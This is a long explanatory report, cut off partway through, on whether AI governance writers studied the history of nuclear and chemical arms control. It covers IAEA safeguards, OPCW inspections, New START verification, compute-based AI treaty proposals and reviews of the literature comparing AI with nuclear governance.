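# Whether AI governance scholarship ignored the history of arms control

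## The claim and the treaty experience it refers to

AI governance is the study and making of rules, standards and institutions for artificial intelligence, from company policies to proposed treaties. Arms control is much older. States have tried to limit particular weapons for centuries, and since the mid-twentieth century governments and international agencies have developed detailed procedures for checking compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. The two subjects overlap because some AI researchers, companies and governments now want international limits on advanced AI. Critics sometimes complain that writers on AI governance reinvent arms-control ideas without looking at the treaties in which they were tried.

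In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The complaint matters in practice because whoever builds those tools could draw on the record of earlier agreements.

The strong form of the claim is that AI governance writers did not look at arms control, and proposed declarations, inspections and international agencies as though these had never been tried. The weak form is that they cited the nuclear treaties and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but did not learn how negotiators and inspectors did their work. A long enough list of citations would refute only the strong form.

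New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Most accounts of the treaty give that figure, but fewer mention that the treaty counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many the aircraft could carry. A writer who knows only the cap would misread what the two governments had promised each other. Here, "treaty practice" means knowledge of definitions, counting rules, inspection procedures, and the compromises behind them.

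Popular accounts can also be incomplete. On its podcast, the Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit, has attributed nuclear non-proliferation largely to engineers building the means to verify it. The podcast does not ignore nuclear history, but in *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon (2026), who write from experience in nuclear weapons policy, disagree with its emphasis. They accept that the available technology limited what governments could check, but argue that the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad.

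### What counts as arms control, and what verification is for

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines arms control broadly as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons. This includes treaties that keep a technology from spreading, bans, limits on numbers and rules for conduct in war. This report uses the term in nearly the same way, to mean agreements between states that limit the development, testing, number, deployment or use of weapons.

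Specialists often define arms control more narrowly. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, uses "arms control" for limits on the weapons that states already have, "non-proliferation" for efforts to stop more states from acquiring them, and "disarmament" for getting rid of them. This distinction affects the claim because an AI researcher who has read deeply on the IAEA has studied arms control in the broad sense but may have learned almost nothing about how Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles.

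Verification is the set of procedures by which the parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement, and it never yields certainty. Mayhew and colleagues describe the aim as "sufficient confidence". They treat how much confidence is sufficient as a political judgement that depends on the parties' relations, their past compliance and the damage a violation could do. That potential damage changes as arsenals shrink. Hiding a tenth of 4,000 warheads barely affects the balance, but hiding a tenth of 100 could matter a great deal. An inspection system that is good enough for one treaty could therefore be too weak for its successor.

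Closer inspection also creates a security risk for the inspected side, because accurate data on missile locations helps a treaty partner check a declaration but would also help it aim at the missiles. Negotiators have handled this by writing protocols that limit inspectors to a list of permitted acts, on the principle that "everything not explicitly allowed is banned", in the words of Mayhew and colleagues.

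### Checks inside a state and checks between states

Panda and McKeon distinguish two major kinds of nuclear verification and complain that writers on AI conflate them. IAEA safeguards work inside a state. They are meant to establish that a civilian nuclear programme is civilian, by detecting in good time any diversion of enough material for a weapon. Arms control verification works between states, with each party to an agreement checking whether the other's observed behaviour fits the restrictions both accepted. These checks follow no general template. They can be highly intrusive, as under the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the stations that monitor for nuclear tests.

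Inspectors also look for different things under safeguards and under bilateral arms treaties. According to Mayhew and colleagues, safeguards inspectors mainly check whether a state has left a plant or a stock of material out of its declaration, which calls for constant scepticism and wide access. Under a bilateral arms treaty, the parties mainly check whether the declared weapons match the declaration and stay under the agreed limits, and they guard their military sites more closely. An AI agreement could call for either kind of checking. A rule against secret training runs would require a search for undeclared activity, while checking a ceiling on the computing power of known data centres would be more like counting missiles.

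Treaty records suggest that who inspects depends strongly on the number of parties. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones, so inspection by an agency is common in multilateral treaties but not automatic.

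The nuclear distinction also does not hold for chemical weapons. Their inspectorate is an international agency, like the IAEA, but it has overseen the destruction of weapons as well as checking civilian factories.

### The IAEA: material accounting and a race against time

Safeguards are technical measures to verify that nuclear material in peaceful use is not used in weapons, and the IAEA applies them in 192 states, according to Madden in *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. They declare what they hold and where, and report changes.

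The core of the system is bookkeeping. For a plant that handles material in bulk, the basic sum is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the measured stock at the start of the period, X is everything that came in or that the plant produced, Y is everything that left, and PE is the measured stock at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a plant begins with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350. Its books show 350 kilograms. If the staff can find only 347, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain the gap, as could residue in the pipes or theft. Inspectors take their own measurements and samples so that they need not rely on the operator's figures, and they use seals and cameras to keep track of material between visits.

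The agency judges how much missing material matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary lists this as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing and are not critical masses. The imaginary plant's 3 kilograms are less than one significant quantity, but the same loss three years in a row would exceed it.

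The goal also has a time component. The agency estimates how long a state with everything else ready would need to turn each form of material into metal bomb components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for pure compounds and fresh mixtures, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. Detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. In practice, the agency's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, several times longer than the conversion estimate for the metal.

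In Iran, the IAEA could not meet such goals once it lost access. It withdrew its inspectors in June 2025, after Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the director general's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. That is at most about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By November the agency had gone five months without verifying this stockpile, against a goal of one month, and had lost what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran replied in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Material accounting allowed a precise estimate of what the agency could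 no longer verify, but it could not secure access for inspectors.

Inspectors had found a different weakness in 1991, when they discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that safeguards on declared sites had missed. The agency's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that adopt it. The IAEA reported that in 2024, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force, and 137 of them also had an additional protocol. The agency could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material, declared or undeclared, was in peaceful use.

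The agency carried out more than 3,000 "in-field verification activities" in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out just under 3,000, in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which also reports nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Writers sometimes describe these activities as "3,000 inspections a year", which overstates the number of inspections because the category also includes other visits, such as those to check a facility's design.

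### The OPCW: declarations, routine visits and an unused power

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon. About 100 inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify compliance. Member states had to declare their stockpiles and production plants, and inspectors verified the destruction. The United States eliminated the last declared stockpile in 2023, bringing the total destroyed worldwide to 72,304 metric tonnes of chemical agent.

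Declarations also cover parts of the civilian chemical industry, since many ordinary chemicals can be used to make weapons. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants to check that nobody is producing weapons there. Mayhew and colleagues note that regular inspections generally happen no more than three times in ten years, which they attribute to the cost of inspections and the disruption they cause, especially to civilian businesses. Weekly AI inspections of commercial data centres would demand far more of companies than chemical firms have accepted.

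The convention also has a stronger tool for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection. Any member may demand that the OPCW inspect a site in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it. The accused state may not refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. Few arms agreements go further on paper, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

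States have had many opportunities to request challenge inspections. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. One reason for such restraint, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, is that states tend not to invoke the power when the suspected violator has a great-power patron. The formal right of access depends on a government being willing to make the accusation.

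Syria also shows how misleading declarations can be. It joined the convention in 2013, declared an arsenal and gave it up for destruction. In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared chemical munitions there, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The Assad government had fallen by then and the new authorities were cooperating, but access was still slow. The OPCW (2026) reported that it postponed a visit to one military base in 2025 because nobody could guarantee the team's security, and reached the site only in January 2026.

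### New START: two states checking each other

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010 and, from February 2011, inspected each other with no agency involved. The treaty limited deployed warheads as well as the missiles, launchers and bombers that carry them. Earlier treaties had mainly counted missiles and bombers, partly because they are much easier to count than warheads.

The system began with twice-yearly data exchanges, in which each side listed its treaty-limited weapons by number, type and location. Between exchanges, each side notified the other when, for example, it moved a missile or took one out of service. The parties followed each item from the day it entered the accounts until it was destroyed or converted, which Mayhew and colleagues call the lifecycle principle. To go undetected, a false entry had to agree with everything else the other side knew, including its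 satellite imagery.

Each side could check a sample of the other's lists through up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites holding only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could keep covered, so the inspectors learned the number but very little about the design. START I, the 1991 predecessor, had a heavier verification regime, and Mayhew and colleagues identify cost as the main reason the two governments replaced it with a lighter one.

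The arrangement broke down well before the treaty ended. Both governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, complaining that Western travel restrictions put its own inspectors at a disadvantage. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Moscow said it would stay within the numerical limits, but the data exchanges stopped. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. New START therefore went without the inspections it provided for during nearly six of its fifteen years. It is still useful as a model of procedure, but its history is evidence against the idea that procedure can survive a collapse in political relations.

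### Why AI proposals settled on compute

Inspectors need something they can count, and data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hide. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, is easier to inspect because it consists mostly of specialised chips, which a small number of companies design and manufacture. Developers of the most capable models have needed large numbers of these chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines what nuclear experience implies for AI, concentrating on development that relies on thousands of such chips. Like nuclear material, the chips are a scarce, hard-to-make physical input that a state could declare and an inspector could find.

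Compute verification means checking how AI chips are used in order to judge whether an agreement on AI is being kept. *If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the underlying bargain as one in which each side may use its racks of computers for some purposes but not others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same machines can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors must learn something about the computation itself as well as count chips. But developers and governments will want to keep the details secret. Arms inspectors faced the same problem under New START, when warheads were covered during inspections. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, describes cryptographic techniques that let one party prove it ran a particular program on particular data without revealing the data.

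The comparison has a weak point because better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips, while eight kilograms of plutonium has much the same significance from one decade to the next. Any compute threshold would need revising, and a treaty would have to specify who revises it.

### Four grades of engagement

Choosing between the strong and weak forms of the claim requires a way to tell a passing mention from real study. The scale below was made for this report and is not an established measure. The sample sentences are invented.

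| Grade | What the writer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names a treaty or agency | "The world needs an IAEA for AI." |
| 2 | Draws a general lesson from its history | "The Cold War showed that rivals can keep an agreement when each is able to check the other." |
| 3 | Studies a specific mechanism | "New START let hosts cover their warheads during a count; data-centre operators could likewise screen off equipment that has no bearing on the limit." |
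| 4 | Uses negotiating or inspection records, or works with practitioners | "Three former inspectors took part in our mock data-centre visit, and at their suggestion we settled the rules for equipment covers before the first inspection." |

If the strong form of the claim is right, most of the literature should fall below grade 1. The weak form implies that many works reach grade 1 or 2 and very few go higher. A large body of work at grade 3 would count against both forms, though a defender of the weak form could still reply that reading about an inspection procedure is different from having negotiated one.

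The grade is based on the kind of evidence a writer used, not on whether the conclusion is right. A former negotiator can draw a poor analogy, and a one-line reference to the IAEA may be enough for an argument.

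## The case that AI governance and arms control grew apart

Most of those who describe a gap between the two fields come from the nuclear side, and their strongest argument starts from who developed each technology. Governments developed nuclear weapons, so the people who learned to limit and inspect them worked for governments or agencies that governments had set up. Private companies lead the development of advanced AI. Their engineers have had little reason to meet former weapons inspectors, and few treaty negotiators have had reason to learn how companies train models. On this view, AI writers looking for precedents found the names of nuclear institutions more easily than the bargains and procedures that made those institutions work.

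### The Washington roundtable

Members of both communities met in Washington on 10 February 2026. The hosts were the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, which also funded the event. According to FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), over 60 people attended from the national security, nuclear and AI policy communities, and they worked in government, think tanks, universities, industry and philanthropy. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, also gave their views.

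Participants observed that policymakers often know too little about what current models can and cannot do to write precise rules, and that AI developers often know too little about nuclear operations, command arrangements and crisis decision-making to anticipate how their systems would behave in those settings. Several speakers called this a "translation problem" between communities that "do not yet share language, assumptions, or incentives". The diagnosis carries more weight than a complaint from one community would, because people from both were present and the criticism applied to both.

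However, the ignorance they described mainly concerns AI inside the nuclear enterprise. Much of the discussion dealt with eight ways armed forces could use AI in nuclear systems, from weapons research to early warning and the transmission of orders. The policy options the FAS drew from it include a ban on AI launch authority and a special testing regime for nuclear uses. A developer could know nothing about how an early-warning centre reports to the president and still have studied New START closely. The roundtable is therefore good evidence that the two communities know little of each other's work, but much weaker evidence that writers on AI treaties skipped the earlier treaties. Participants often compared AI with nuclear weapons, and they doubted that anyone could build a full counterpart of the non-proliferation regime for AI.

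An essay that Panda wrote for participants before the meeting comes closer to the claim. The IAEA can use physics to say, largely in advance, how much plutonium or enriched uranium matters. Panda argued that nobody can name the equivalent amount of compute, because data, training methods and system design also affect what a model can do. States have also always monopolised the nuclear material in weapons programmes, whereas private firms develop, make and distribute AI chips.

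Panda also recalled that, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons renounced them and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear-armed states to work towards disarmament. Panda thought that AI proposals such as Andrea Miotti's 2023 plan for a global cap on compute should take this history into account, and called it "a tall task" to find comparable terms for countries that have advanced AI, nearly have it or have none.

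The separation view is most useful here, because a plan that copies the inspections but offers states nothing in exchange leaves out much of the reason they accepted inspectors. But Panda did not say that Miotti had overlooked this point, and he added that specialists still disagree about the lessons of the nuclear age, so it is hard to blame AI writers for missing those lessons.

### When safeguards and treaty verification run together

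In September 2026 Panda and McKeon made a more specific criticism, writing that AI thinkers who borrow from nuclear history "appear to flow freely" between IAEA safeguards, which check a civilian programme inside a state, and arms control verification, in which treaty partners check each other. They support the technical work on AI verification, calling it "sorely needed", and expect the difficulty to come later, in turning it into a diplomatic agreement and lasting institutions. They don't say how many thinkers confuse the two, and they name none where they make this criticism.

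In *We Need AI Treaties*, from the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, for example, the speaker says adversaries could not agree on nuclear limits until they could verify "the number of warheads" and tell whether a nuclear device was "for a weapon or a power plant". The speaker then says the United States and China need similar verification technology before they can agree on limits for AI.

Under treaties such as New START, two nuclear-armed rivals counted each other's warheads. The IAEA's task is to tell weapons programmes from power programmes, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its checks only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China are nuclear-armed states under the treaty, so neither has had to open its weapons programme to the agency. The IAEA precedent therefore does not show that Washington and Beijing would admit international inspectors to their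 most sensitive sites. New START is a closer precedent, but China was not a party to it.

The confusion would do practical damage in a draft agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sets out a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China must declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computation, and neither may carry out an undeclared one. If a drafter copied New START, with lists from each side and a quota of inspections to sample them, every run inspected could match its declaration while another went ahead in an unlisted building. The nuclear treaty could rely on sampling partly because each side's satellites could watch for missiles and bases missing from the lists. A data centre may be just as visible from above, but a photograph of its roof doesn't show what the chips inside are computing.

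If an AI agreement between two rival governments copied the IAEA's wider powers to look for undeclared activity, training runs would be harder to hide. But both governments would have to let an outside body search their territory, possibly including military and intelligence sites, which is more than either has accepted for its nuclear weapons. It is therefore a mistake to assume that they would accept such an agreement as readily as a bilateral treaty.

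A drafter can legitimately borrow from both models when doing so knowingly. Daley's design combines records and inventories that resemble safeguards with a bargain between two rivals. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat controlled by both governments would compare those records with chip inventories, and could request managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions, when the evidence pointed to a breach.

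### Whether the obstacles were political

Panda and McKeon also expect politics to be a bigger obstacle to AI verification than technology, as they think it was in the nuclear case. The podcast instead puts technology first and agreement afterwards.

Daley describes an episode that helps to decide between them. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley notes that each government chose its number by weighing how much doubt it would accept against the risk that inspectors would spy, not by technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks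 failed to produce a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which needed intrusive checking.

Technology mattered, because the two governments would have had much less reason to argue about visits if seismographs could have settled every case. The podcast is therefore wrong more in emphasis than in fact. But Khrushchev could not have learned from any instrument available in 1963 that seven visits were acceptable, and on that point this history supports Panda and McKeon.

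Daley goes further and argues that better technology can make agreement harder. Improved analysis of monitoring data would catch more violations, but it would also let the inspecting state infer more secrets from the same data. The inspected state would then want to disclose less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the resulting doubt to demand still more checking. He also doubts that a state with a large lead would join if it expected the lead to last. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes. Daley thinks the 1963 dispute "should be required study" for anyone designing limits on AI, but he offers no evidence that the designers have neglected it.

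### Arms control's own lack of preparation

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but that neither its diplomacy nor its verification methods are ready for frontier AI in warfare. Fujimoto and Benz, who both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, conclude that AI researchers must take a leading role in the research that would close this gap. If they are right, someone writing about AI governance could read every inspection protocol and might still not find a usable method, and arms control has to learn from AI research as well as the other way round.

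Fujimoto and Benz draw their best evidence from the INF Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Because the two missiles carried different warheads, inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, without much disruption to the base. A trained expert on either side could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz see nothing comparable for AI. Researchers in interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, have not yet produced evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive. AI also develops so quickly that it may change while negotiators are still talking. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states make their activities more transparent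 without accepting limits.

The paper is about military AI, such as autonomous weapons and command systems, and its argument applies only partly to compute verification. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track even when they cannot interpret the model running on them. The missing measurement is a much more serious problem for an agreement on how a weapon's software may behave.

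Fujimoto and Benz also illustrate how loosely the two fields' vocabularies still fit together. They define military AI arms control as diplomatic frameworks that limit the development and deployment of dangerous military applications. Their "prominent example" is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal under which states would deter any rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. This is deterrence, as they say themselves, and it involves no agreement to verify. They also use nuclear policy to represent chemical and biological weapons policy, which leaves out the inspectorate with the longest experience of checking commercial chemical plants. They explain that the nuclear record is the most extensive case of hostile superpowers building verifiable measures, and that AI researchers already have some intuitions about it. They call for the two fields to collaborate, but they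 blur the basic distinction between arms control and deterrence.

### Statements from Geneva and elsewhere

Diplomats and disarmament experts in Geneva have discussed AI for several years, but usually without asking what inspectors could teach the designers of an AI agreement. At a July 2024 meeting to prepare the next review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, calls for more attention to AI "pervaded diverse discussions", according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank. Those calls were about the implications of AI for nuclear policy, and the commentary urged diplomats to hesitate.

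The clearest call from Geneva for contact between the communities came in 2025 from Gosia Loy of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (Maigné, 2025), a report from a UN conference, quotes her as saying that engaging the technology community was not a "nice to have" for defence policymakers and that involving it from the outset was "absolutely indispensable". Loy was speaking about security and defence frameworks, and her remark puts the duty to reach out on policymakers.

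Others in the nuclear field also look for fault among their own colleagues. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Jones (2025) finds nuclear experts already working on military AI but wants "broader strategic engagement". Jones suggests they help AI companies improve their voluntary safety policies and invite company staff to their workshops. Murphy spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with the first cohort of a training programme on AI and nuclear policy, and similarly concludes in *Two Black Boxes* that AI innovators and nuclear policymakers urgently need "shared literacy".

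In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, an article for the magazine Arms Control Today, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe an April 2026 meeting to test whether the relevant communities could reason together before a crisis. The organisers started from the view that no single group, whether companies building AI, governments or security specialists, understands the whole problem. Shaw, Herzog and Potter regret the lack of a standing forum to bring these groups together. The organisers assumed the groups were separate from the start, so the meeting could hardly have established that they were.

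The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, comes closest to the weak form of the claim. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency before the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology, and Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, finds the AI debate "full of references to the past". This counts against the view that AI writers ignored nuclear history. She objects to "simple analogies" and "ahistorical juxtapositions". People often argue, for instance, that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises centred on disagreement about where that line lay, and that negotiators settled it through long political, legal and technical work. States also adopted the instruments they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones.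 She knows the agency's history in detail, but her remarks on the AI debate rest on a few prominent examples.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes the irony that analogies with nuclear arms control became popular again just after several of the treaties had collapsed.

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, argues on thinner evidence that AI firms are building a regime of their own beside the existing ones. Sofi's first piece of evidence is a job advertisement from the AI company Anthropic for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. One advertisement cannot establish a pattern, and this one supports the opposite reading about as well, since a company that hires for knowledge of chemical weapons is bringing in outside expertise.

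### Who counted anything

Almost all of these statements are impressions. Panda and McKeon, Röhrlich and Jones draw on their expertise, Murphy on a visit, and the FAS on a discussion among people who chose to attend. Expert impressions are evidence, particularly when people from different institutions form similar ones independently. But nuclear specialists may notice clumsy analogies more than careful papers, which give them less to criticize.

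The only direct numerical comparison of the two groups comes from *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat now at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, along with a group engaged in unofficial expert dialogues on AI safety. Each person rated the feasibility and value of twelve possible topics for US-China talks from 1 to 5. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation was valuable. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix vulnerabilities in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic on nearly every topic.

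The sample is tiny, and Kimmel recruited it through professional contacts and referrals. The poll also measured expectations, so it cannot show whether the optimists had read less about past treaties. It probably understates any gap, because AI safety experts who join dialogues with China are the most likely to have met diplomats. Kimmel's example of excessive hope is *Plan A*, a scenario with declarations of compute and a pause in AI training by 2029. The scenario does include arms control analogues, but Kimmel objects that it misjudges China, which appears to be racing for nuclear parity and is reluctant to negotiate limits while it is behind.

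In a survey by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, respondents saw the main barriers to governing AI in advance as a lack of political priority, legal authority, technical knowledge and common interests. The survey covered AI governance in general, so it cannot show whether the field has learned from arms control.

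There are also signs of contact between the two fields. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) presents work from a two-day event in April 2026 where about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students used arms control datasets to draw lessons for AI. Panda and McKeon themselves propose an exchange between verification experts from both.

Testing whether AI governance scholars ignored arms control requires counting what they published. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, counted 43 works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case.

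## The case that AI governance has studied arms control from the start

The oldest study in Hatz's review dates from 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That date is stronger evidence against the charge of neglect than the total of 43, because it places the study of nuclear history among the field's earliest work. The two fields also overlap at Hatz's own workplace, a nuclear disarmament centre in Uppsala, where a working group studies the connections between disarmament and AI governance, according to Uppsala University's *International AI Governance*.

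### How Hatz found the 43 works

Hatz searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, along with the preprint server arXiv and the open web. She paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "nonproliferation", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace", and included only English-language journal articles, preprints and policy reports. She then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed references in the works she selected.

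Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the comparison between AI and nuclear technology without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no explicit recommendations about AI, and works that argued for extending existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

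This selection would have excluded a one-line call for an "IAEA for AI", so the 43 works go deeper than passing mentions. But it leaves out arguments about extending treaties to autonomous weapons, which probably removes much of what disarmament specialists have written on AI. Hatz's nuclear domain is also much wider than arms control. It covers nuclear power, deterrence and Cold War rivalry, including a study of the space race, but would exclude a paper that drew its lessons only from chemical weapons inspections.

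Hatz sorts the works into four areas according to the problem they address:

- the early development of nuclear technology and the first attempts to govern it;
- international security and strategy, including deterrence and technology races;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation inside a country.

Arms control belongs mostly under institutions and agreements, where Hatz cites ten works that discuss the IAEA as a model and five that draw on the history of arms treaties to explore limits on military AI. Under domestic regulation, she cites seven works that draw lessons from nuclear power and other industries on oversight, liability and accident reporting. Supervising a power station has little in common with inspecting a rival's missile base, and excluding those seven leaves 36 works.

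Hatz also finds that researchers' choice of precedent has changed. Early studies tended to examine the 1940s, when scientists and governments were still working out the implications of nuclear weapons, and early work on strategy often concerned military AI. More recent authors compare AI with later developments in nuclear history, such as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control agreements. Hatz thinks the shift reflects how fast AI has developed, and warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

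The shift is less clear than this summary suggests. A 2019 article on the United Nations and existential risk already used the IAEA as a model, and one of the studies Hatz counts as early came out in 2022. The growth in the number of studies is clearer. Hatz does not identify which of her references are the 43, but judging by the works she discusses, about six appeared before 2020 and more than half in 2024 or 2025. The claim that AI governance has studied arms control from the start therefore rests on a small group of authors.

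### From Szilard to military AI

Katja Grace wrote the 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She examined whether Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk, as people had claimed. She consulted primary and secondary sources and conducted two interviews. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the nuclear historian how a patent could have helped Szilard, since patents usually make inventions public.

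According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace concluded that Szilard's secret 1934 patent neither kept the technology hidden nor brought it to the military's attention. Persuading physicists to withhold their results worked better, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to withhold a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several powers then started weapons programmes. Grace thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project, but it fell so far behind for other reasons that this may have made little difference. MIRI noted that nobody had independently checked these conclusions.

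Szilard asked fellow scientists for voluntary restraint, and one laboratory's refusal was enough to end it. No governments had agreed to anything, so the study is not strictly about arms control. But it checks a popular analogy against the historical record, as Röhrlich wants the AI debate to do.

Edward Geist came closer to arms control in a short 2016 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, subtitled "we must manage it instead". Hatz cites Geist among those who doubted that governments could verify limits on software, and who concluded from nuclear experience that norms, transparency, confidence-building measures and communities of experts were valuable. In 2025 Geist co-wrote *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* for RAND, a US research organisation.

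### Maas's three lessons

Matthijs Maas, then a doctoral researcher in law at Copenhagen, developed this line furthest for military AI. His acknowledgements thank participants in a 2016 conference on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, so he was probably working on it at about the same time as Geist. In *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control for the Responsible Governance*, Maas (2018) disputed two assumptions he found in the debate: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that conflict with their perceived interests. He argued from the nuclear record that states had slowed, channelled and sometimes averted the spread of nuclear weapons, and that small groups of experts had helped bring about arms control.

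Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, added a further lesson and gave the argument its full form.

The first lesson is that institutionalised norms can slow proliferation. States come to share an expectation that they should not acquire or use a weapon, and then build treaties, agencies and habits around it. Maas cites research on why states seek nuclear weapons, on states that could have built them and chose not to, and on Ukraine's decision to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory. Maas also cites a 1963 memorandum by Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, on how nuclear weapons might spread with and without a test ban.

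The second lesson concerns epistemic communities, networks of experts whose shared understanding of a problem shapes what governments think possible. Here Maas could draw on Emanuel Adler's 1992 study of how national groups of experts helped develop the idea of nuclear arms control and spread it between countries. Fujimoto and Benz cite the same study.

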